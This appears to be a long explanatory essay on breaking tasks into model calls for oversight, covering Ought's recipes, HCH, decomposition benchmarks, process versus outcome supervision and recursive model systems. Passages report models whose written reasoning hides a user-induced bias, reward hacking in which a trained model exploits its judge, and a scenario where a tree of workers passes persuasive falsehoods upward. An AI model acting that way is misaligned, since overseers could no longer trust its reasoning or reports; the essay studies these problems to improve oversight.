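The rise from 38% to 69% is far too large to be due to chance. The rise from 55% to 69% is less certain, and would be only borderline statistically significant if the two scores came from separate samples of 100. On word overlap, the best version scored about the same as the trained model that Dasigi and colleagues published in 2021, which reached about 33% on the test questions that needed no table or figure. Ought had not tuned its program for that measure.

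Reppert and colleagues say the methods finished in the same order as in the participant-flow study, and take this as some evidence that the approach is general. The order matches for arms and adherence, but not for experiments, where the new selection method did better with pruning than without it. On QASPER, it did worse with pruning, by two questions. Better selection and examples for answering clearly helped in both studies.

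Dasigi and colleagues, who created QASPER, had also traced much of the difficulty to finding the evidence. When they gave their model the correct evidence, its score on answers taken directly from the text rose from about 31 to 54. Its most common serious error was to call an answerable question unanswerable, much like Ought's baseline on adherence. Later work suggests that finding the evidence remained hard. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) concludes that retrieval is the main obstacle, although it used a harder version of the task in which a program must also find the right paper among many similar ones. *VecTree-RAG* (2026) describes a system that uses one method to find the paper and another to find the evidence inside it, and reports an answer score of 0.800 on 300 QASPER questions. Its set-up differs too much from Ought's to compare this score directly with the 69%.

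### A shallow program

The winning program checks every paragraph separately, then writes one answer from those it kept. This is the method for beginners in the Primer's *Long Texts*. The answering call receives all the selected evidence at once and does any remaining reasoning in a single step, whereas the person at the top in HCH sees only short answers from below. The study therefore shows that a model can sort useful paragraphs from useless ones by looking at them separately, but it gives little evidence on whether workers who each see a fragment can reason their way to a conclusion.

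The improvements came from examples for answering, which add no steps to the program. Pruning and added context do add steps, and neither helped consistently. Examples also convey the expert's standards implicitly. An expert who includes the daily intake in an answer shows that numbers matter without having to write a rule. This saves a great deal of work, but it is in tension with Ought's hope of making reasoning explicit.

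Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that existing decompositions, including their own to some extent, were fairly simple even when they made hundreds of model calls. They left more complex ones to future work. They did not try a deeper tree on either of these tasks, so the results cannot show whether one would have done better or worse.

The team favours the simpler program because it generalises. The arms branch of the placebo recipe would be useless for a paper on machine translation. The program from this study needed only new examples to go from medicine to language processing, and an expert can supply those without knowing anything about prompts or algorithms. This is a practical advantage, and the 69% score on unfamiliar papers is good evidence for it. But without examples from the new domain, the score was 55%. The selection method also did slightly worse than monoT5 when the team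 tried it on placebos, so it is not better for every question.

The authors also argue that people can inspect how the program works. For any paragraph, a developer can look at the model's most likely reply other than "not mentioned" to see what it picked out. A single prompt containing the whole paper offers nothing similar. How useful this is to a reader depends on how much the program selects. The baseline gave the user one paragraph to check, often the wrong one. For the experiments question, the new method found most of the relevant paragraphs, but only about one in seven of its selections was relevant.

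## Does splitting a task make the reasoning checkable?

The case studies showed that developers can find a recipe's mistakes by reading its trace. It is less clear whether a trace would help someone judge an answer they can't check any other way. In an appendix, Reppert and colleagues classify process supervision along seven dimensions. The table uses these dimensions to compare Ought's case studies with the oversight HCH is supposed to make possible.

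| Dimension | Ought's case studies | Oversight of the HCH kind |
|---|---|---|
| Causality: do the steps produce the answer? | Partly, because separate calls pass text to each other | It has to hold at every node |
| Content: what do the steps do? | Mostly help the model use long texts | Any reasoning the task needs |
| Designer: who arranges the steps? | The developer, with occasional choices by the model | Whoever works at each node |
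| Purpose: what is the splitting for? | Accuracy, balanced against sound and readable reasoning | Conclusions a person would reach with far more help |
| Goal: why check the steps? | To repair the program | To decide whether to trust an answer |
| Supervisor: who checks? | The developer | The person relying on the answer |
| Ground truth: does the checker know the correct answer? | Always | No |

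The last row makes the biggest difference, because someone who does not know the correct answer has to suspect every step equally and cannot be sure there is a mistake to find. The film-review judges were in that position and often disagreed. Ought published no similar test of its recipes, though one would have been simple to run. It could have shown people the traces of right and wrong runs without the gold standard, and checked whether they could tell right runs from wrong ones better than people who saw only the final answers.

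### What separate calls guarantee

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader cannot tell from the text whether the model needed that reasoning to reach its answer. It may have written a justification for an answer it would have given anyway.

Reppert and colleagues offer a way round this. One call writes the reasoning, and a second call receives only that text and produces the answer. If Q is the original material, X the text that passes between the calls and A the answer, the arrangement is

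Q → X → A

Anything in A that depends on Q must have come through X. If X leaves out what a placebo contained, anything the second call outputs about it is only a guess.

This guarantee rules out any other route, but it doesn't show that every sentence of X mattered, because the second call may ignore most of X. Reppert and colleagues also require that the second call have no other information that would let it solve the task directly. The Primer's recursive recipe does not meet this condition, because its last call sees the original question and could answer it from training alone. The placebo recipe comes closer, because it combines the verdicts of the two branches with ordinary code that a reader can inspect.

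The reasoning inside each call also remains hidden. The adherence program shows which paragraphs the model used, but the model weighs them in a single call. Splitting a task makes the hidden parts smaller, which helps only if a person can judge each part from its input and output.

### Testing whether the reasoning matters

Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, tested in 2023 whether isolation makes written reasoning a better guide to how a model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, call reasoning "faithful" if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They compared three ways of producing it:

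- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one piece of text and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them, still in one piece of text.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes subquestions, and separate calls answer each one without seeing the original question. The model can use the replies to fill in later subquestions. When it has enough, a final call receives the question and all the subanswers.

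One of their example questions is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In the factored version, one call identifies Scooby-Doo as a Great Dane, another gives the size of a Great Dane and a third gives the size of a pouch. None of the three calls includes the original question. The model writes the subquestions itself, whereas in most of Ought's recipes the developer set them in advance.

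The researchers used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets and a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. Since nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, they measured how its answers changed in three tests. In the first, they cut the reasoning short. In the second, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and had the model continue from there. In the third, the user said they thought a particular wrong option was correct.

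| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity to cutting | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy change after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 72.8% | – | – | −34.1 points |
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | – | – | −16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | −21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | −29.1 points |
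| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | −9.2 points |

The sensitivity score is roughly the percentage of answers that change, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text.

A mistake in the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time with an ordinary chain of thought, and about a third of the time with factored decomposition. The benefit of isolation is clearest in the last column. The user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy more when the model wrote subquestions in a single text than when it used an ordinary chain of thought, but the loss fell to 9.2 points when separate calls answered the subquestions. A call that receives only a question about Great Danes cannot be swayed by the user's opinion about pouches. However, the final call sees the original question again, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that it can still disregard subanswers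 that do not fit its bias.

The suggestion did not appear in any of the reasoning that the researchers examined. Anyone reading it would have found an argument for the wrong option and no sign of why the model had chosen it.

In another bias test, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". This hardly affected any of the three reasoning methods, so the evidence for factored decomposition comes mainly from the other tests. The researchers studied only one model. They also chose the worked examples for the factored prompt and then reused them for the other methods, which may have favoured factored decomposition.

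Factored decomposition was also 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, and sometimes the subanswers supported several options and the model picked one without explaining why. Checking the written steps is worthwhile when the answer follows closely from them. Someone still has to do it, because a program that always relies on its subanswers will also rely on false ones.

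### Newer models and a second opinion

In 2022, decomposition also seemed likely to improve answers. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Press and colleagues from that year that even when a model could answer every subquestion correctly, it got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time because it failed to combine the facts.

The accuracy benefit of splitting a task has shrunk. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions that take several factual steps, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. People checked every decomposition by hand, so wrong answers could not be due to bad decompositions. In one condition, the model answered the subquestions one at a time, without seeing the original question or the other steps. This raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter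 Qwen model by 29.3 points on one dataset. But for GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, it lowered accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset.

Madhwal and colleagues also used decomposition to compare a model's direct answer with the one it reached through subquestions, and had the model say "I don't know" when the two conflicted. This detected wrong answers better than standard measures of model uncertainty. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct direct answers were in some cases more than 50 times as likely to agree with the decomposed answer as to conflict with it. That ratio doesn't show whether wrong answers conflict more often than right ones, since it would be 19 even if right and wrong answers both agreed 95% of the time. The error-detection results are better evidence that wrong answers conflict more often.

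An overseer can notice that two answers conflict without knowing the correct one, whereas Ought's developers never had to work without the correct answer. In a related 2022 study by Xie and colleagues, people who could ask a model subquestions became better at telling when it was right, as Reppert and colleagues report. Neither method helps when the model makes the same factual error in both answers, because the answers then agree.

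### How errors add up

At depth 2, with three subquestions per node, the Primer's recursive recipe makes 17 model calls. Suppose that each call is right 95% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the answer needs all 17 to be right. The chance of a run without errors is

0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42

Taking a majority vote of three attempts at every step helps a great deal. If p is the reliability of one attempt, the vote is right with probability

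p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.857 + 0.135 ≈ 0.993

All 17 steps then succeed with probability 0.993¹⁷, or about 88%. This takes 51 calls instead of 17. It also requires a way to count votes, which is easy for a yes-or-no step but much harder for a step that writes subquestions.

The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Three attempts by the same model at the same prompt are all affected by anything confusing in the prompt and by the model's errors about the subject. Voting would not have fixed the error about blinding in the arms branch of the placebo recipe, for example, because that error appeared every time.

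Suppose each attempt is still right 95% of the time, but some errors affect all three attempts at once and the rest occur independently.

| Share of errors common to all three attempts | Reliability of a step after voting | All 17 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 88% |
| Half | 97.3% | 63% |
| Four fifths | 96.0% | 50% |
| All | 95.0% | 42% |

If half of the errors are shared across votes, no number of votes per step can raise the last figure above 65%. Using different models or differently worded prompts may help, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

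A person who reads the trace could catch errors that every copy of the model makes. If a reviewer corrects four out of five wrong steps, each step is right 99% of the time after review, and a 17-step run succeeds about 84% of the time. But a reviewer without the correct answers will also object to some correct steps. If the reviewer objects to 5% of them, a 17-step run with no errors has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm.

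The 42% figure also underestimates how often the final answer is right, because some steps in a recipe turn out not to matter. In the placebo recipe, the paragraph branch gave the right verdict although the arms branch failed. In Anthropic's experiment, about two thirds of the answers from factored decomposition stayed the same after the researchers planted a mistake. This helps accuracy but makes oversight harder, because an overseer who finds a faulty step may not know whether the answer depends on it.

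### Objections that better steps would not remove

Some questions make sense only to someone who has studied the subject for years. A critic of Ought's early experiments gave an example from theoretical physics: how a field theory behaves when a certain symmetry breaks. The critic argued that once someone understands the question well enough to divide it, dividing it may be no easier than answering it. Someone replied that one knowledgeable person could list approaches for others to pursue, but conceded that passing a big question along as short ones might lose too much information to recover.

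Madhwal and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of that loss on much easier material. In another condition, their models followed the same verified plan but saw all of it at once. Compared with answering directly, accuracy averaged over the three commercial models and six datasets was 0.7 points lower when the models saw the whole plan and 3.4 points lower when they saw one isolated subquestion at a time. The whole-plan prompt also included worked examples, so isolation may not explain the entire gap. These questions split cleanly into parts, and the loss would probably be larger on a design problem where every part affects the others.

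Sudden insight is a different difficulty. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, a post on an AI alignment discussion site, uses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as its test case. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house, x, add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems, and said he had simply known what form the answer would take. It is hard to see what subquestions would have led a group of people to that answer.

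One answer, in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, is that Ramanujan's thinking was probably not so different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a system that could imitate them could imitate him. This helps HCH, which can use a brilliant person at every node, but not an overseer who wants to see the reasoning. For the overseer, a better answer is that checking an insight can be much easier than having it. The puzzle requires x² = n(n + 1)/2. Anyone can confirm that x = 204 and n = 288 work, because both sides equal 41,616. The house numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706. Splitting the work of checking would be enough here, even if nobody could split the discovery. Ought had made a similar bet when it switched to factored evaluation. The bet fails for ideas with no short proof, such as a hunch that one economic policy will work better than another.

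In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the deeper problem that a system may not inherit the good qualities of its parts. He draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker follows rules for moving pieces of paper and so runs a program that converses in Chinese. No single step involves understanding Chinese, but Yudkowsky argues that we can't infer from this whether the whole system understands it. Similarly, every step of a large tree might look harmless while the tree as a whole works toward a result that no worker intends or notices.

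Stuhlmüller's point that a tree of workers can run any algorithm gives Yudkowsky's objection some support, because the tree could run an algorithm that none of its workers understands. Defenders of factored cognition reply by asking what a scientist can do with knowledge in one head that a group can't do with the same knowledge spread among its members. That reply addresses what the group can achieve, but Yudkowsky's objection is also about whether anyone would notice if the group went wrong.

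A developer can read all the rules that combine the steps in a program as small as the placebo recipe, and the arms branch shows that doing so can expose a bad interaction. This check gets weaker as the tree grows, and it fails once no single person can read the whole program. Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that he could not find "any concrete setup" in which all the parts of Christiano's scheme worked at once. The recipes were concrete, but they do not settle that dispute because they left out the training loop and most of the depth. They are more relevant to Christiano's narrower claim that breaking questions into pieces was a fairly easy case which existing models could probably handle.

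Critics have also described how a large tree could mislead its user without any worker meaning to. A worker far down might return an urgent, persuasive claim instead of an answer, and the worker above might find it compelling and pass it on. Since each level chooses what to pass up, the claims that reach the top could be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. One of these critics conceded that regular experiments would make the problem less severe by refuting some of the claims. Ought's trees were too small to show whether this selection effect occurs.

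### Training on steps and training on answers

Ought's recipes used models without further training, but process supervision can also mean training a model on its reasoning steps. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 theoretical result that gives some reason to expect this to help. Wies and colleagues showed that a model can learn some otherwise unlearnable composite problems if its training data include the intermediate steps.

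*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of these two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary-school maths problems. Some versions learned from whether the final answer was right, while others learned to imitate solutions written by people. Most versions also used a second model, a "judge", to score 96 attempts at each problem and choose among them. The researchers trained one judge on whether final answers were right and another on human labels for individual steps.

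| Training | How the program picks a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitates human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Answer-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitates human solutions | Answer-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitates, then learns from the answer-trained judge | Answer-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
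| Imitates, then learns from the step-trained judge | Step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers but differed more in the reasoning. When the model was rewarded only for right answers, about one in eight of its right answers contained a faulty step, even with a judge choosing the solution. A developer who looked only at final answers would have missed these mistakes.

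The answer-trained judge did nearly as well as the step-trained one. Its scores agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the right-or-wrong answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their dataset. In simple arithmetic, checking the steps may be the easiest way to predict whether the answer is right.

The error rates for steps are also rough. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and rises to 22.8% if one was enough. The 3.8% likewise ranges from 0.5% to 7.1%. Like Ought's developers, the people who labelled steps for the judge could see the correct answer.

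Outcome-based training later had a major success with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its precursor, R1-Zero, learned to reason from automatic rewards for correct answers and the right format, without human examples of reasoning. DeepSeek's developers had tried using judges for individual steps early on but dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from its technical report, they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a model-based judge of steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's flaws.

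A recipe avoids the problem of defining a step because the developer has already written the steps, but deciding whether each one is correct remains as hard as before. Training hard against any learned judge also risks reward hacking, whether the judge scores steps or whole responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case in which the judge scored the helpfulness of responses. The model learned to write responses that the judge rated highly but people would not prefer, and it could get worse at complex reasoning. This matters for oversight because a model trained for a judge's score may write steps that are less useful to a human reader.

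Work from 2026 tends to combine feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) observes that rewards for final answers are hard to cheat when a reliable program checks them, but don't show which steps helped. Learned judges of steps give more detailed feedback but can be biased. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that rewarding only answers can teach a model to take shortcuts, while rewarding steps can make its reasoning needlessly long.

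The most relevant new result is a way to train a model to check reasoning steps without human labels for those steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Its reward depends only on that prediction, but it learns to check the steps carefully because doing so improves the prediction. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions, had an F1 score of 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning. It scored higher than every trained step judge in the comparison and than GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which were only prompted, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini.

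Checking steps this way takes much less human work than it did for Uesato and colleagues, who needed people to produce 9,856 step labels, but it still requires solutions whose final answers someone can mark as right or wrong. A checker for the questions that most concerned Ought, such as long-range forecasts, would have to learn from problems with known answers and then recognise bad steps in a quite different kind of argument. A score on mathematics cannot establish that it would do so.

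## Who should write the decomposition, the developer or the model?

In most of Ought's recipes, a programmer decided the steps and the model carried them out. This makes oversight easier, because anyone can read the program before it runs and see what it will do with a paper. But every new kind of question takes expert time, and the program can't handle cases its author didn't foresee. For example, the placebo recipe has no step for opening supplementary files, so it can't find a placebo description that appears only there.

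A model that writes its own steps can adapt them to each paper, but then someone has to check the plan as well as the work. A bad plan can be harder to notice than a bad step, because every subquestion may get a correct answer even if the subquestions together leave out something important.

### First attempts with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Ought tried to automate decomposition long before it built ICE. In October 2019, it reported on two projects with GPT-2. The first used Complex Web Questions, a dataset with questions such as which school Ernest Rutherford attended is the newest. GPT-2 split each question into subquestions, and the system looked up the answers on Google and combined them. The system got about 30% of the questions right. Ought gave no score for answering the questions without splitting them, so we can't tell how much splitting helped.

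For the second project, Ought compiled its own estimation questions. To estimate the number of cells in a certain frog, for example, the steps should be to find the volume of the frog and the volume of one cell, then divide. GPT-2's steps matched the human-written steps 15% of the time. That is low, but the measure is strict, because dividing the frog's weight by the weight of a cell would work just as well and would presumably count as a miss.

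GPT-2 could learn these decompositions only from examples in a rigid format. Ought settled on the format partly by measuring how quickly the model's prediction error fell as the dataset grew. Each halving of the error required multiplying the amount of data by a constant factor. If that factor were 10, cutting the error to a quarter would take 100 times as much data. Ought described the results of both projects as "initial (weak) evidence" that training language models to decompose questions might be promising.

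EleutherAI, an open research collective, tested GPT-3 on a simpler problem in which the researchers supplied the procedure. The model had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 after seeing ten examples. One version of the examples showed every intermediate step, and another showed only the answer. A third version padded the answer-only prompt with spaces to test whether the model did better just because a longer text gave it more computation.

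| Depth of nesting | Step by step | Direct | Direct, padded | Wrong steps | Malformed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 13.9% | 33.8% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 79.6% | 46.3% |

Writing out the steps helped a great deal at every depth, and the padding did not. But the model wrote all its steps in one text, so this experiment didn't test isolated workers. A second task, with functions defined in terms of other functions, came closer because it used separate prompts for splitting a problem and for combining the results. Accuracy was 22.0% at depth 1, compared with 2.8% for direct answers, and fell to 0.9% at depth 3. Errors in the worked examples may have contributed. One example that EleutherAI prints gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38 = 76, where the total is right but both terms are wrong.

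The same approach failed on MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored 22.5% at best, compared with 20% for guessing. A single algorithm solves all the nested expressions, but each word problem needs its own plan. GPT-3 could follow a procedure someone gave it, at least for a few steps, but it couldn't work out a new one for each problem.

### Tuning a program that a person wrote

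Reppert and colleagues expected that language models would eventually create the decompositions, find out why they failed and rewrite them. Developers soon learned to automate one part of this job, the wording of prompts. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a system in which the developer declares each step by its inputs and outputs, such as a question and a paragraph as inputs and an answer as the output. A compiler then produces the prompts and adjusts them to improve the program's quality or cost. In the published tests, fairly simple DSPy programs did better than systems with hand-written prompts and could use much smaller models.

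This would have saved Ought's engineers some work, since rewording prompts was one of their standard repairs. But the developer still decides what the steps are, and better prompts can't supply a missing step. A compiler that keeps whichever prompt scores best also doesn't check whether the step still does what its name suggests.

### Models that call themselves

Later systems let the model write the program as well. In *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a model works in a programming session and can open a new session for any subtask. The new session returns its result to the one that opened it. In the experiments, opening sessions recursively was crucial for solving the tasks.

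Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, applied a similar idea to very long inputs. A recursive language model, or RLM, works as follows:

1. The program stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a short description, including the text's length and its first few words.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces, often in a loop.
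3. Python runs the code and keeps the results as variables. The model sees only the beginning of any printed output.
4. The model writes more code in response, and the cycle repeats until the code stores a final answer.

The workers in Ought's Mosaic experiments also passed pointers to long texts instead of copying them. Unlike in the Primer's recursive recipe, the model can look at one result before deciding what to do next, and can fix its code if the code fails.

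The researchers set a maximum depth. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths the models it calls can themselves be RLMs. The table shows results on two tasks. In OOLONG, the model has to label nearly every line of a long list and count the labels, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to consider nearly every pair of lines.

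| Main model | Task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Deeper trees helped GPT-5 most on the harder task. This is some of the best evidence so far that depth itself is useful, though it comes from only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder did worse at depths greater than 1, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its coding. It made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them.

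An independent reproduction, Wang's *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), got less encouraging results with two other models on shorter OOLONG texts. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the text directly, 60.0% as an RLM at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, but it had scored 0% only because the answers it found weren't in the required format.

Wang also tried a simple search for a number hidden in a long text. DeepSeek found the number every time when it read the text directly, in an average of 3.6 seconds. At depth 2, it found the number 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. Once, when asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, it instead gave the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126). Wang used 20 questions per condition and ran each only once, so small differences mean little. Some RLM failures were again formatting errors,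 such as when Kimi K2 returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself.

### Fixed plans against chosen ones

These experiments compare decomposing a task with not decomposing it. A few others are directly relevant to who should write the decomposition, and most of those support giving the model some kind of plan.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. They ran it alone, as an RLM that chose its own decomposition, and as an RLM given written hints about how to decompose the problems.

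| Version | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| RLM, own decomposition | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without the hints, the RLM did far better than the plain model at chess and logic but much worse at maths and computer science. Adding them made it better than the plain model in every subject. The hints added 15 points overall, more than the 12 points gained by turning the model into an RLM. They also required far less work from the developer than a full recipe would.

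Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, went further and took the control code away from the model. Their system, λ-RLM, has a small library of tested operations, such as splitting a text, applying a step to every piece, filtering the pieces and merging the results. A planner arranges these operations, and the language model only answers questions about pieces short enough for it to handle well. If n is the length of the input, τ the largest piece the model may receive and k the number of parts in each split, the depth of the tree is

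d = ⌈logₖ(n/τ)⌉

Splitting a 128,000-token input four ways at each level, down to pieces of 8,000 tokens, gives a tree of depth 2 with 16 pieces at the bottom. A supervisor can therefore work out the size and cost of a run in advance. An ordinary RLM has no such bound and is not guaranteed to stop. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) mathematically defines a similar self-calling model, whose output is undefined if a call never returns.

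Roy and colleagues justify splitting the input into short pieces with a model of how accuracy falls with input length n, A(n) = A₀ · ρ^(n/K), where A₀ is the accuracy on very short inputs, K is the size of the context window and ρ is at most 1. If ρ were 0.5, a full window would halve the accuracy, while a piece one eighth as long would keep 92% of A₀. Splitting helps only if the results are merged reliably, so λ-RLM uses ordinary code to merge them.

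λ-RLM beat the standard RLM in 29 of 36 combinations of model and task, and ran three to four times faster. The average gain was as large as 21.9 points for weak models and 18.6 for medium ones. This is the clearest published win for fixed control, but it comes with two qualifications. Weak models often write broken code, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding bugs, not from better plans, and it could shrink as models improve. The operations also suit the kinds of task in the test, such as search, counting and comparing pairs. The result says little about a task that nobody had in mind when designing the library, which is where a model's freedom to choose should matter most.

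A plan also helps only if the model can carry it out. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested their trained model, RLM-27B, on chains of four tasks, where solving each task unlocked the next. It completed 55.2% of the chains. When given a hint to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, it completed only 47.2%. After training on examples of that strategy, it completed 77.5%.

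The training of RLM-27B also tested who should plan. For each of eight benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 read records of a smaller model's attempts, proposed a program for solving that kind of task and built artificial practice tasks. The smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, then worked through the practice tasks with the program as a hint, and the researchers trained it on its successful runs. Its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5, compared with 52.9 when the same model practised without the hints and learned only from rewards.

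Although the averages differ, each version did better on four of the eight benchmarks. The imitator won by larger margins and took 6.5 turns per task, compared with 16.1 for the other version. A stronger model did the planning, roughly as Ought's engineers had done with ICE. But that model had information about which kinds of task the test would contain, so the experiment doesn't show how well such training prepares a model for unexpected kinds.

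### Checking a plan that a model wrote

By mid-2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming assistant, could do this kind of planning by writing a script that coordinates tens to hundreds of copies of the model. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for splitting up long jobs. A model working in a single context may stop early, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when judging them. It can also lose track of the original instructions as it repeatedly summarises its progress. Anthropic adds that developers' fixed workflows tend to be generic because they have to cover every case, while the model can now write one for the job at hand, but it gives no measurements comparing the two.

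The largest example in Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* is a translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. One workflow worked out how the new code should manage memory. Another had hundreds of copies of the model rewrite the files, with two reviewers for each file, and a third kept repairing the result until the build and tests ran without errors. The translation took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The new version was not yet in use when Anthropic announced it.

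No one could have read this work as it was produced, because it averaged 68,000 lines a day. Other copies of the model checked it, along with a test suite, which checks outcomes. Translating a program suits this arrangement unusually well because the old version defines what the new one should do, whereas a policy question or a long-range forecast has no test suite.

How much of the plan a person can check in advance differs from system to system:

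| System | What people fix | What they can read before a run |
|---|---|---|
| Ought's recipes | The steps, their order and the prompts | Nearly the whole plan |
| DSPy | The steps and their order | The steps and the tuned prompts |
| λ-RLM | The operations and the rules for combining them | The plan and a limit on its cost |
| Claude Code workflow | The request | The script the model has written |
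| RLM | The request and general instructions | Only those instructions |

An RLM writes its code a piece at a time, so nobody can see the complete plan until the run is over. A Claude Code workflow is written as a script before it runs. The user has to confirm a workflow the first time one starts, and according to Anthropic's documentation, users can read the script and run it again. A saved script is in effect a recipe written by a model. This removes much of the labour of writing recipes and keeps one of their main advantages, which is that a person can review a recipe once and reuse it many times. That advantage depends on the reviewer understanding the task well enough to notice a missing step.

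A script can also restrict what each copy of the model can do. Anthropic suggests denying powerful actions to the copies that read untrusted public text, and letting separate copies act on what they report. A supervisor can confirm that this restriction is in place without following any of the model's reasoning.

### Ought's six steps by late 2026

Reppert and colleagues listed six developments that would lead from their hand-run method to an automated one. The record so far is uneven:

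1. Programmers improve a decomposition many times a day. This has probably become easier, since a model can draft a new script from a short request, but Anthropic gives no figures for how often people revise one.
2. Decompositions become more complex. The Bun translation, with its several stages, reviewers and repair loops, is far more elaborate than anything Ought built. Many RLM runs are still simple, however many calls they make, because they ask the same question about every piece and count the answers.
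3. Tools lead developers from a wrong result to its cause and suggest a repair. The evidence here is thin. DSPy's compiler improves a program without explaining to anyone what was wrong with it.
4. Models learn to use those tools. Claude Opus 5.5 did part of this when it read records of another model's attempts and proposed a program for each kind of task.
5. Models decompose, debug and revise while they work on a task. RLMs and Claude Code workflows both do this.
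6. Decomposition becomes cheap enough to compete with a single call. Training helps, as RLM-27B used about half as many tokens as the same model before training. But Anthropic warns that workflows use substantially more tokens than ordinary sessions. For GPT-5, the typical RLM run cost less than a direct call, but a few runaway cases made the average higher.

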